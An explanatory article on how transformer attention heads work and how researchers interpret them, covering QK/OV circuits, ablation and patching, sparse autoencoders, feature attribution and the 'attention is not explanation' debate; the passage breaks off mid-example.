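# What makes attention patterns in transformers interpretable

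## How attention heads work and how researchers read them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It takes in text as a sequence of small pieces and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. For example, in "Mary said she", a head can carry information about "Mary" to "she". Each head produces a table of weights, called its attention pattern, that shows how much each piece draws on itself and on each piece before it.

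Researchers began plotting these tables soon after transformers appeared, because they look like something a person could understand. Some heads follow a simple rule, such as always attending to the previous word, and a single sentence can describe the whole table. Other heads follow no rule that anyone has managed to state. Telling these cases apart is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations and not only its inputs and outputs.

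### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on what precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. This matters for reading heads because much of what some heads do is join the pieces of split words.

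The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In a standard layer, attention heads move information between positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

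Because layers only ever add to it, the residual stream after layer *n* is a plain sum:

residual stream = embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer *n*

A researcher can attribute parts of the vector to particular components, but its individual numbers mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space that represent a recognisable property of the text.

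The outputs of the heads within a layer also add together. Textbooks usually describe stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding each product to the residual stream independently. Without this equivalence, it would make little sense to study one head at a time.

### One head, step by step

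A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. The vector xᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*. The steps below describe what the head does, leaving out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector just before it enters the head.

1. It computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Their length *d* is often 64 or 128.
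2. For each position *i* and each position *j* at or before it, it takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of *d*. The result is the attention score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.
3. It applies the softmax function to each row of scores: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where *m* runs over the positions up to *i*. The weights in a row are now positive and sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
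4. It averages the values with those weights and maps the average back to the full length of the residual stream: outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The model adds this output to the residual stream at position *i*.

In matrix form, the attention pattern is A = softmax(QᵀK / √d), with queries and keys as the columns of Q and K. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax saturates and training stalls.

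Take the three tokens "Mary", "said" and "she", and a head with *d* = 4, so that √d = 2. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| said | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| she | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

From "she" to "Mary" the dot product is 2·1 + 0·1 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 4, and the score is 4/2 = 2. From "she" to "said" the score is 0, and from "she" to itself it is 1. The exponentials of 2, 0 and 1 are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. For "said" the two available scores are both 0.5, so the weights are equal, and "Mary" can attend only to itself. The full pattern is:

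| Attending from | to Mary | to said | to she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1.00 | – | – |
| said | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| she | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The weighted average of the values at "she" is about (2.0, 0.09, 0.24, 0), with most of it coming from "Mary". W_O turns these four numbers into an update to the residual stream at "she", which later layers can use, for instance, to raise the probability of a word that suits Mary.

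### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product W_QᵀW_K, the QK circuit, which determines the scores and therefore the pattern of where the head attends. W_V and W_O act only through the product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. Elhage and colleagues, who drew this distinction, fold the √d into the weights and write the pattern as A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x) and the head's output as (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x. The symbol ⊗ means that A and W_O W_V act on different sides of the data, with A mixing positions and W_O W_V transforming the vector at each position.

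*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* justifies treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment. If you run a model made only of attention layers, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity therefore comes from forming the patterns. This separation is mathematical, though, and a trained model may still learn the two circuits together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary evidence that in real models the choice of where to attend and the choice of what to move are coupled.

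An attention pattern shows only the QK half of a head. If the value at "Mary" in the example were (−3, 0, 0, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0, 0), the weights would be the same, but the head would write nearly the opposite vector. If the value were zero, two thirds of the attention from "she" would go to a token that contributes nothing. This second case is common, because many heads attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches. The value-weighted pattern partly fixes the problem by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. In the example, it gives 2.0 for "Mary", 0.09 for "said" and 0.24 for "she". This reveals when a heavily weighted token contributes little, but values of (3, 0, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0, 0) still give the same result.

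### Methods for reading a head

Researchers can guess what a head does by looking at its attention patterns, but they need interventions to support a claim about cause. The most recent methods try to explain why an attention score came out as it did, and those explanations also need support from interventions.

#### Inspecting patterns

An attention visualization tool takes a passage of text and shows each head's pattern on it, usually as a heat map. A good tool does this for many passages. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer from the AI company Anthropic that gathers examples from a large dataset and groups them by how strongly the head attends.

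Kadem and Zheng (2026) stress in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that such inspection is correlational, because a pattern can match a person's idea of what matters while the model's answer depends on something else. The heat map can also mislead in a less obvious way, because its axes show tokens but the head reads the residual stream, which after the first layer also holds information added by earlier layers. Luger and colleagues traced one head's puzzling attention to the word "a" to information about Zambia, which an earlier head had copied to that position and which the token itself could not have revealed.

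#### Numerical head scores

A large model has too many heads to inspect one by one, so researchers score each head on how closely its attention follows a suspected rule, then rank the heads by score. The best known of these measures is the induction score. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so in a text of the form A B … A it should attend from the second A back to B. The induction score is the head's average attention weight on all such pairs. Luger and colleagues compute it on ordinary text. An older variant, the prefix score, uses repeated strings of random tokens so that the head can't rely on normal word statistics.

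A head score detects only the rule it was designed to measure. In the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found heads that perform induction on looser matches than identical tokens, such as a shared vowel sound at the ends of lines of verse. The induction score misses these heads because it counts only identical tokens as matches. A low score therefore rules out only the behavior that the score measures.

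When researchers have no candidate rule for a head, they often start with principal component analysis, which projects a set of vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. A head's queries, keys and outputs sometimes form clusters in this projection, which hints that the head has several distinct behaviours. Luger and colleagues use the method to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Clusters may differ in ways that never affect the attention score, and the projection may miss real differences that lie in directions with little variance.

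#### Multiplying out the weights

This method needs no text at all. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the residual stream that the head reads is just the token embedding. Writing W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding, two products then describe the head completely, apart from the effects of position:

QK table: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, one attention score for each pair of attending and attended token

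OV table: W_U W_O W_V W_E, the change in each next-token logit for each attended token

Elhage and colleagues read rules linking three tokens (skip-trigrams) directly from these tables. The tables cover every pair of tokens, which no sample of text can do, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to take in without a summary. To detect copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own probability, they use the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some token when the head attends to it.

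Other limits are harder to get around. Scores in different rows of the QK table can't be compared directly, because the softmax depends only on differences within a row. Adding 10 to every score for one attending token, for example, leaves its attention weights unchanged. An entry near zero may mean only that another head already performs that function. Heads beyond the first layer also read the output of earlier layers, not just token embeddings. In a model with only attention layers, one can still account for this by multiplying out further terms, but MLPs are nonlinear, so the products no longer fully describe a model that includes them.

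#### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can change something inside the model and see how its output changes. In ablation, they remove a component and measure the change in loss, accuracy or a chosen logit. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of pushing the model into a state that never arises in normal use. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, in 2019 and found that most of them contributed little to the tasks tested.

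Activation patching is more specific, because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input. For example, the clean prompt might be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions, denoising and noising. In denoising, the researcher copies a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model now answers "Paris", that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the head's original output was necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can supply the same fact, because restoring one head may bring the answer back even though corrupting one doesn't remove it.

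Path patching traces the route by which a head has its effect, which neither of the previous procedures does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses it to study how the model GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right person's name. The researcher patches one sending head, freezes all other heads at their original activity, and records how the query, key or value of a later head changes. Because the frozen heads cannot relay the effect, a change in the later head's query or key shows that the sending head influences where the later one attends. Researchers can also intervene on the attention pattern itself. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes work that raised the attention score from one token to another and observed the result.

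Interventions provide causal evidence that heat maps and scores lack, but they still only measure how important a head is on the inputs tested. An ablation may show that a model needs a head to answer questions about capitals but reveal nothing about the rule that determines where the head attends. Other heads can also sometimes compensate for the missing one.

#### Sparse autoencoders

To state a rule one needs a vocabulary, and tokens are often the wrong one. A residual stream vector seems to hold more features than it has dimensions, with many of them overlapping, so no single entry corresponds to a single property. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull the features apart. It takes in an activation vector x and computes

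z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is a much longer list of feature strengths, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes the network to explain each vector with few features. Barez and colleagues explain why the penalty falls on the sum and not on the number of active features: a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They also note that researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_dec, since otherwise the network could shrink every strength and enlarge the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

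A sparse autoencoder gives a list of active features for each token, each with a direction in the model's own space. Usually a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label is only correlational and does not show what changes in the computation when the feature is on or off. They use the model's weights instead. Multiplying a feature's direction by W_U predicts which tokens it promotes, and multiplying it by the next layer's W_Q and W_K predicts how it shifts the queries and keys there. To check the token predictions, they ran 16 tests in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, pairing features that had a clear token prediction with matched features that did not. Depending on the test, removing the feature with the clear prediction moved the predicted token's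 logit more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

An autoencoder trained on the output of an attention layer finds interpretable features of that output. Jermyn and colleagues observe that these features do not help explain how attention patterns form, and that the heads contributing to a feature vary from prompt to prompt, so no feature belongs to a fixed head. To explain a pattern, researchers need features of the head's input.

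#### QK and OV attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and exploit a simple fact: before the softmax, an attention score is linear in the vector at the attending position and linear in the vector at the attended position. Write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and a leftover error, multiply out, and the score becomes a sum over pairs:

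score = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z′_b (fₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_b) + terms with bias and error

Here zₐ is the strength of feature fₐ at the attending token, and z′_b is the strength of feature f_b at the attended token. For one head and one pair of positions, the method ranks the feature pairs by how much each raises or lowers the score.

In the "Mary said she" example, suppose the vector at "she" contains a feature for pronouns and one for feminine words, and the vector at "Mary" contains a feature for names and the same feature for feminine words. The pronoun feature contributes (2, 0, 0, 0) to the query, and the feminine feature contributes (0, 0, 1, 0). The name feature contributes (1, 1, 0, 0) to the key, and the feminine feature contributes (0, 0, 2, 0). The score of 2 then splits into 1 from pronoun with name and 1 from feminine with feminine, and the other two pairings contribute zero.

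OV attribution similarly breaks down what the head writes into contributions from individual features. The contribution of a feature fₛ at the attended token to a feature fₜ in the next layer at the attending token is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and fₜᵀ W_O W_V fₛ. Kamath and colleagues compute this for every head to find which heads carried a given piece of information.

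The researchers checked some of these explanations by intervening on the model. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Attribution pointed to features on the "Sally" token that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features only from the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names.

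The method's main weakness is that it explains individual scores, while the attention pattern depends on how scores compare. In the worked example, the feminine pair adds 1 to the score from "she" to "Mary", but it also adds 1 to the score from "she" to itself, so it doesn't explain why "Mary" scores higher. The pair of pronoun and name explains that. Finding such pairs requires comparing positions by hand, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects scores without leaving a trace in the residual stream. The error terms can be large enough to hide the interesting contributions. Each attribution also covers only one example. Luger and colleagues had sensible attributions for a head that links the two tokens of a year, but they discovered that its strong attention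 stops at 1986 only by testing one year after another in a fixed prompt.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split up the QK circuit differently in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They divide the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts that a person can interpret. Attention scores are high when features in the query and the key align within one of these parts. The paper responds to what they see as a continuing lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

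### Why narrow prompts mislead

Most of these methods need inputs, and a set of prompts built around a single task holds constant many of the things that would distinguish one rule from another. Suppose someone studies the invented head above with a hundred sentences like "Mary said she" and "Anna said she". In every one, the head attends from the pronoun to the name, so the obvious description is that it connects pronouns to names. But a head that connects feminine words to feminine words would produce the same pattern on all hundred. Replacing "Mary" with "queen" lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the weight from 0.67 to 0.42, assuming that only the feminine feature of "queen" matters to this head. Replacing "Mary" with "John" also gives a weight of 0.42, because "John" has only the name feature. Each description is therefore half right, but more sentences with women's names would not have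 shown this. Ablation would only have confirmed that the head matters on those hundred sentences.

The same thing happens with real heads. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own cases and earlier work that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head known for measuring the width of a line of text also connects the pieces of split words. Another is known for picking the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text was a multiple-choice question. Such questions make up a tiny share of the data, so reserving a whole head for them would help a model little. Kamath and colleagues similarly caution that their labels describe only the role a head plays on the prompt under study.

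Broad samples also have limits. Tools tend to show the examples with the strongest attention, which may differ from the far more numerous moderate ones. Many things also vary at once in ordinary text, which makes it hard to isolate what a head responds to. Luger and colleagues studied one head that attends between places and people, and could identify a definite rule only after writing artificial sentences in which a single city was not in the country named. When they returned to the dataset, many of the examples still did not clearly fit that rule.

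## What it means for an attention pattern to be interpretable

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least four properties. Some belong to the attention pattern itself, and others to explanations based on it.

| Property | Question | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a person state a rule that predicts where the head attends? | The rule predicts the pattern on new text |
| Faithful | Does the explanation match what causes the model's output? | Interventions change the output as the explanation predicts |
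| Complete | Does the explanation hold on every input? | A derivation from the weights, or a wide search that finds no exceptions |
| Seed-stable | Would another training run produce the same pattern? | Heads match across runs that differ only in their random start |

None of these guarantees any of the others, as four examples show.

A head that sends nearly all its attention to the first token has a pattern that is easy to read. But if the value vector at that token is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, and it would be wrong to conclude from the pattern that the first token shapes the prediction. A finding about a head on one kind of text may also not hold on another. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that has no measurable effect on Wikipedia text but does affect predictions on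 code from GitHub. A clear pattern in one model is also no evidence that a retrained model would have the same head.

An explanation can be faithful without meeting the other criteria. For example, if patching one head's output restores the answer "Paris", it is faithful to say that this output carries the answer. But that explanation doesn't include a rule for where the head attends. It also covers only one pair of prompts, and a retrained model might use a different head.

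A description of attention that is complete but falls short in other ways is easiest to find in a model with one attention layer and no MLP. The model's QK table covers every input, apart from the effects of position, but it is far too large for anyone to find a rule by reading it. Explaining the output also requires the OV table, and the numbers in the QK table would be different after another training run.

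In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained a sentiment classifier from eight random seeds and got similar attention weights each time. But they could also train a classifier that made nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. The stability across seeds was therefore not evidence that the predictions depended on those particular weights. It also didn't provide a readable rule for the attention pattern or show that the pattern would hold on other kinds of text.

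### A sharp pattern that contributes almost nothing

Suppose the head that attends to the first token gives it 98 percent of its attention, and that this token's value vector has length 0.1 while the others have length 3. The head's output before W_O then has a length of at most 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 3, or about 0.16. If the same 98 percent went to one of the other tokens, the heat map would look equally sharp, but the output would have a length of at least 2.88.

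Models learn this arrangement because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its attention on one token outputs zero only if that token's value is zero. In one of the paper's experiments, a single head had to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce the rest. Training drove one token's value vector towards zero, and the flagged tokens attended to that token.

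In real language models, the first token's value vector is small but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models it is typically three to ten times shorter than the other value vectors in the same head. It also tends to point slightly away from them. A head that attends mostly to the first token therefore still produces a small output.

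*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in BERT. The paper used a value-weighted pattern, but measured each vector's length after applying both W_V and W_O. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the token that separates two paragraphs received large weights but contributed little. Its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, while a word's frequency was hardly related to its attention weight.

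Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how many heads contribute little in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they removed the heads that a given score marked as inactive, then checked accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On average, they could remove more than 12 percent of heads and stay within one percentage point of the original accuracy. A score based only on attention to the first token missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads. In most models, the best score was the length of a head's output vector relative to others in its layer. The removed heads varied with the input, so this does not mean that 12 percent of heads are always useless.

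A strong preference for the first token is still informative. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in three recent models, removing any one of the heads that most strongly preferred the first token barely changed MMLU accuracy. But the same heads may matter elsewhere. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that attend to the first token by default and switch to relevant context when particular trigger tokens appear. The rule "attends to the first token" describes such a head correctly most of the time but leaves out the cases where the head is useful.

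### The argument that attention is not explanation

The best-known dispute over faithfulness began with an older kind of model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector hₜ at each word, which also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ, and the prediction comes from the weighted average:

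prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace used seven two-way classification datasets of film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, news, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge notes. They also tested question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. In the paper's experiments, neither condition held consistently.

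#### Weak agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient records how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change. They ranked the words in each text by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. As a contrast, they ran a simpler averaging model with no recurrence, where the vector at each word depends on that word alone. These are some of the average values of τ between attention and each measure:

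| Dataset and class | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge notes, acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Question answering from two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The much higher values in the last column suggest a cause. In a BiLSTM, the vector at one word may hold information from any other word, but a heat map assigns all of that vector's weight to the word at its position. Jain and Wallace also considered whether irrelevant words had added noise to the rankings. Noise should also have affected the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

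Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument convincing, but offered another way to test whether attention weights are meaningful. They took the weights from a trained BiLSTM, froze them and used them in a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. On IMDB reviews, the simple network reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The order was the same on the three other datasets they tested. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, although this doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own predictions depend on them.

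In 2021, Neely and colleagues compared attention with five standard explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues. If that is typical, attention's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence against attention in particular.

#### Different weights with the same prediction

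For the second part of the argument, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. When they shuffled the weights, the prediction often barely moved, even in texts where one word had received most of the attention. They then searched, separately for each text, for new weights α̃ as different as possible from the original α:

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to a change in prediction of at most 0.01

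The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of attention weights differ, with a maximum of about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by nearly that much. In one negative film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. The clearest exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. Moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

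The formula for the prediction shows why such a search often succeeds. In a two-way classification, the prediction depends on a weighted sum of one number per word, θ · hₜ. If three words have the numbers −3, −3 and 0, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) both give −2.85. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are a great many ways to reach the same total.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce their alternative weights, since a model learns the components that compute attention together with everything else. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first. Their three remaining tests examined how much one can conclude from the alternative weights.

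Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with equal attention weights on every word. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task. If a task doesn't need attention, changing the weights reveals little about whether attention can explain a model's predictions, so they dropped the news and newsgroup datasets.

Training the model from eight random starts showed how much the attention weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes, the weights were already quite different from run to run, which made the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found look less remarkable.

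Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently, using this loss:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

The constant λ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original. On IMDB, one model trained this way had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original and an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as before. For a given distance from the original attention, however, predictions changed more than they had in the text-by-text search. The simple network also usually performed poorly with the new weights, and its F1 score on IMDB fell to 0.700. On Anemia, the new weights worked as well as the originals.

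Jain and Wallace had thus overstated how freely attention weights can vary, but their central finding that a properly trained model can make the same predictions with substantially different attention still held. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Their defence of attention works better for plausible explanations, which people find convincing whether or not they match the model's computation.

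### The case for input saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what people wanted these explanations for. Usually the goal was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user was a model developer, who needs a faithful answer. For that purpose, they argued, there is no good reason to prefer attention to input saliency methods, which exist to answer exactly that question. One common method multiplies the gradient by the input:

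saliency of word *i* = (gradient of the output with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ

The gradient alone shows how sensitive the output is to a change in the word. Multiplying it by the word's embedding xᵢ estimates how much the word contributed. Other methods erase the word or pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer. These methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step on that path, by which point the vectors may already combine information from several words.

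Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems. Erasing a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may change its answer for that reason alone. Some methods give unreliable results, and a list of word scores can't fully explain how a nonlinear model combined the words. The list also doesn't show what any particular attention head did, which Bastings and Filippova treat as a separate and legitimate research question.

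### What carries over to transformers

The finding that attention weights hardly matter depends heavily on the recurrent design. A BiLSTM has already spread information between words before its attention layer acts, so it can often do without useful attention weights. In a standard transformer, attention is the only way to move information between tokens. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that changing the weights had little effect when a recurrent model classified a single text, but seriously hurt performance in translation, in tasks with two texts, and in models built on self-attention, the kind transformers use.

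The problem of mixed vectors does carry over to transformers, as in the case of the head that attended to the word "a" to get information about Zambia. The gap between a token's attention weight and its contribution also carries over, and Kobayashi and colleagues measured it in a transformer.

Different attention weights can also produce the same output in a transformer. Take a head whose value vectors have 64 numbers, attending over 100 tokens. To keep its output unchanged, a new set of weights must satisfy 64 equations, plus one more to keep the sum at one. That leaves at least 35 independent directions in which the 100 weights can change without affecting the output. In 2020 work summarised by Bibal and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues therefore separated the part of the attention that affects the output, which they called effective attention, from the part that does not. For some tasks,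 there are also proofs that many attention patterns solve the whole task.

A plausible heat map can mislead in transformers as well. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained several kinds of model, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but the words no longer stood out in the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps wrongly judged the models unbiased.

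Another difference is that the 2019 papers were about why a model made one particular decision, while most research on transformer heads is about what a head does in general. For example, evidence that a head usually links verbs to their objects supports a claim about the head but does not explain any single prediction.

### Where the dispute stands

Recent reviews take a middle position. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervention. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute by separating plausibility from faithfulness. That overstates the 2019 paper, which took the distinction from earlier work and concluded that the answer depends on which kind of explanation one wants. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, likewise warns against treating visible attention weights as a faithful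 causal explanation. His survey gives standard transformer attention 6 out of 10 for interpretability and reserves 10 for a full causal account of what the heads do, which no method he reviews achieves. The scores are his own judgement and add no new evidence.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Bibal and colleagues considered the question open in 2022, partly because many studies judge attention against gradient methods that can themselves mislead. Interventions avoid that problem, but Kadem and Zheng point out that tests based on removing components assume that each component matters the same amount whether or not the others are present. This is false when one head can compensate for another, so a small effect from removing one head is not enough to reject an explanation of what it does.

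## What can be read in single-layer models

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, the QK and OV tables describe each head almost completely. These models are therefore the best place to see how much reading a head can reveal.

### From weights to skip-trigrams

Let tᵢ be the vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position *i* and zeros elsewhere, so that W_E tᵢ is that token's embedding. After the attention layer, the residual stream at *i* is this embedding plus what each head *h* has written there. Multiplying by W_U gives the logits:

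logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from a token to the logits. The first term depends only on the current token and is a bigram table, showing how much each token raises the logit of each possible next token. For example, "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama". The heads also predict some common word pairs, so this table mostly fills in what they miss.

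Each head's term involves the token it attends to, the current token and the predicted token. Together they form a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely next". For example, a head might implement the rule "keep … in → mind". If the head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 after "keep the deadline in", and the OV table's entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3 (both numbers are invented), it adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the logit of "mind". This multiplies the odds of "mind" relative to an unaffected token by about six.

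Now suppose the same head also handles "keep … at → bay", with the same numbers. The OV table then has an entry of 3 from "keep" to "bay" as well. But this table depends only on the attended token and the predicted one, so the head also adds 1.8 to "bay" after "keep the deadline in", and to "mind" after "keep the wolves at". A head can only represent a rule as a product of two parts:

f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C)

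Elhage and colleagues found many such by-products in their models and call them bugs, although they are probably a worthwhile trade-off for the model overall. The reason the model favoured "keep in bay" is hard to work out from its output alone but immediately clear from the two tables.

By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of these models mainly copy earlier tokens, in places where those tokens could plausibly come next. A few heads attend mainly based on position. Some rules in the tables, such as "Israel … K → nes", make sense only with outside knowledge. This one spells the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

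Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The tables are large, but nothing about the algorithm remains mysterious. Chris Olah, a co-author, revisited the paper in a 2025 note for Anthropic and explained that they often relied on eigenvalues because they could not yet extract features.

### When tokens compete for attention

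The skip-trigram description leaves out an effect of softmax, which divides by a sum over all available tokens. Each attention weight therefore also depends on the tokens the head does not favour. Elhage and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this dependence makes a one-layer attention-only transformer more than a list of skip-trigrams. Adhikari (2025) later took up the point in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*.

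Shlegeris's example has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three characters and must predict the fourth.

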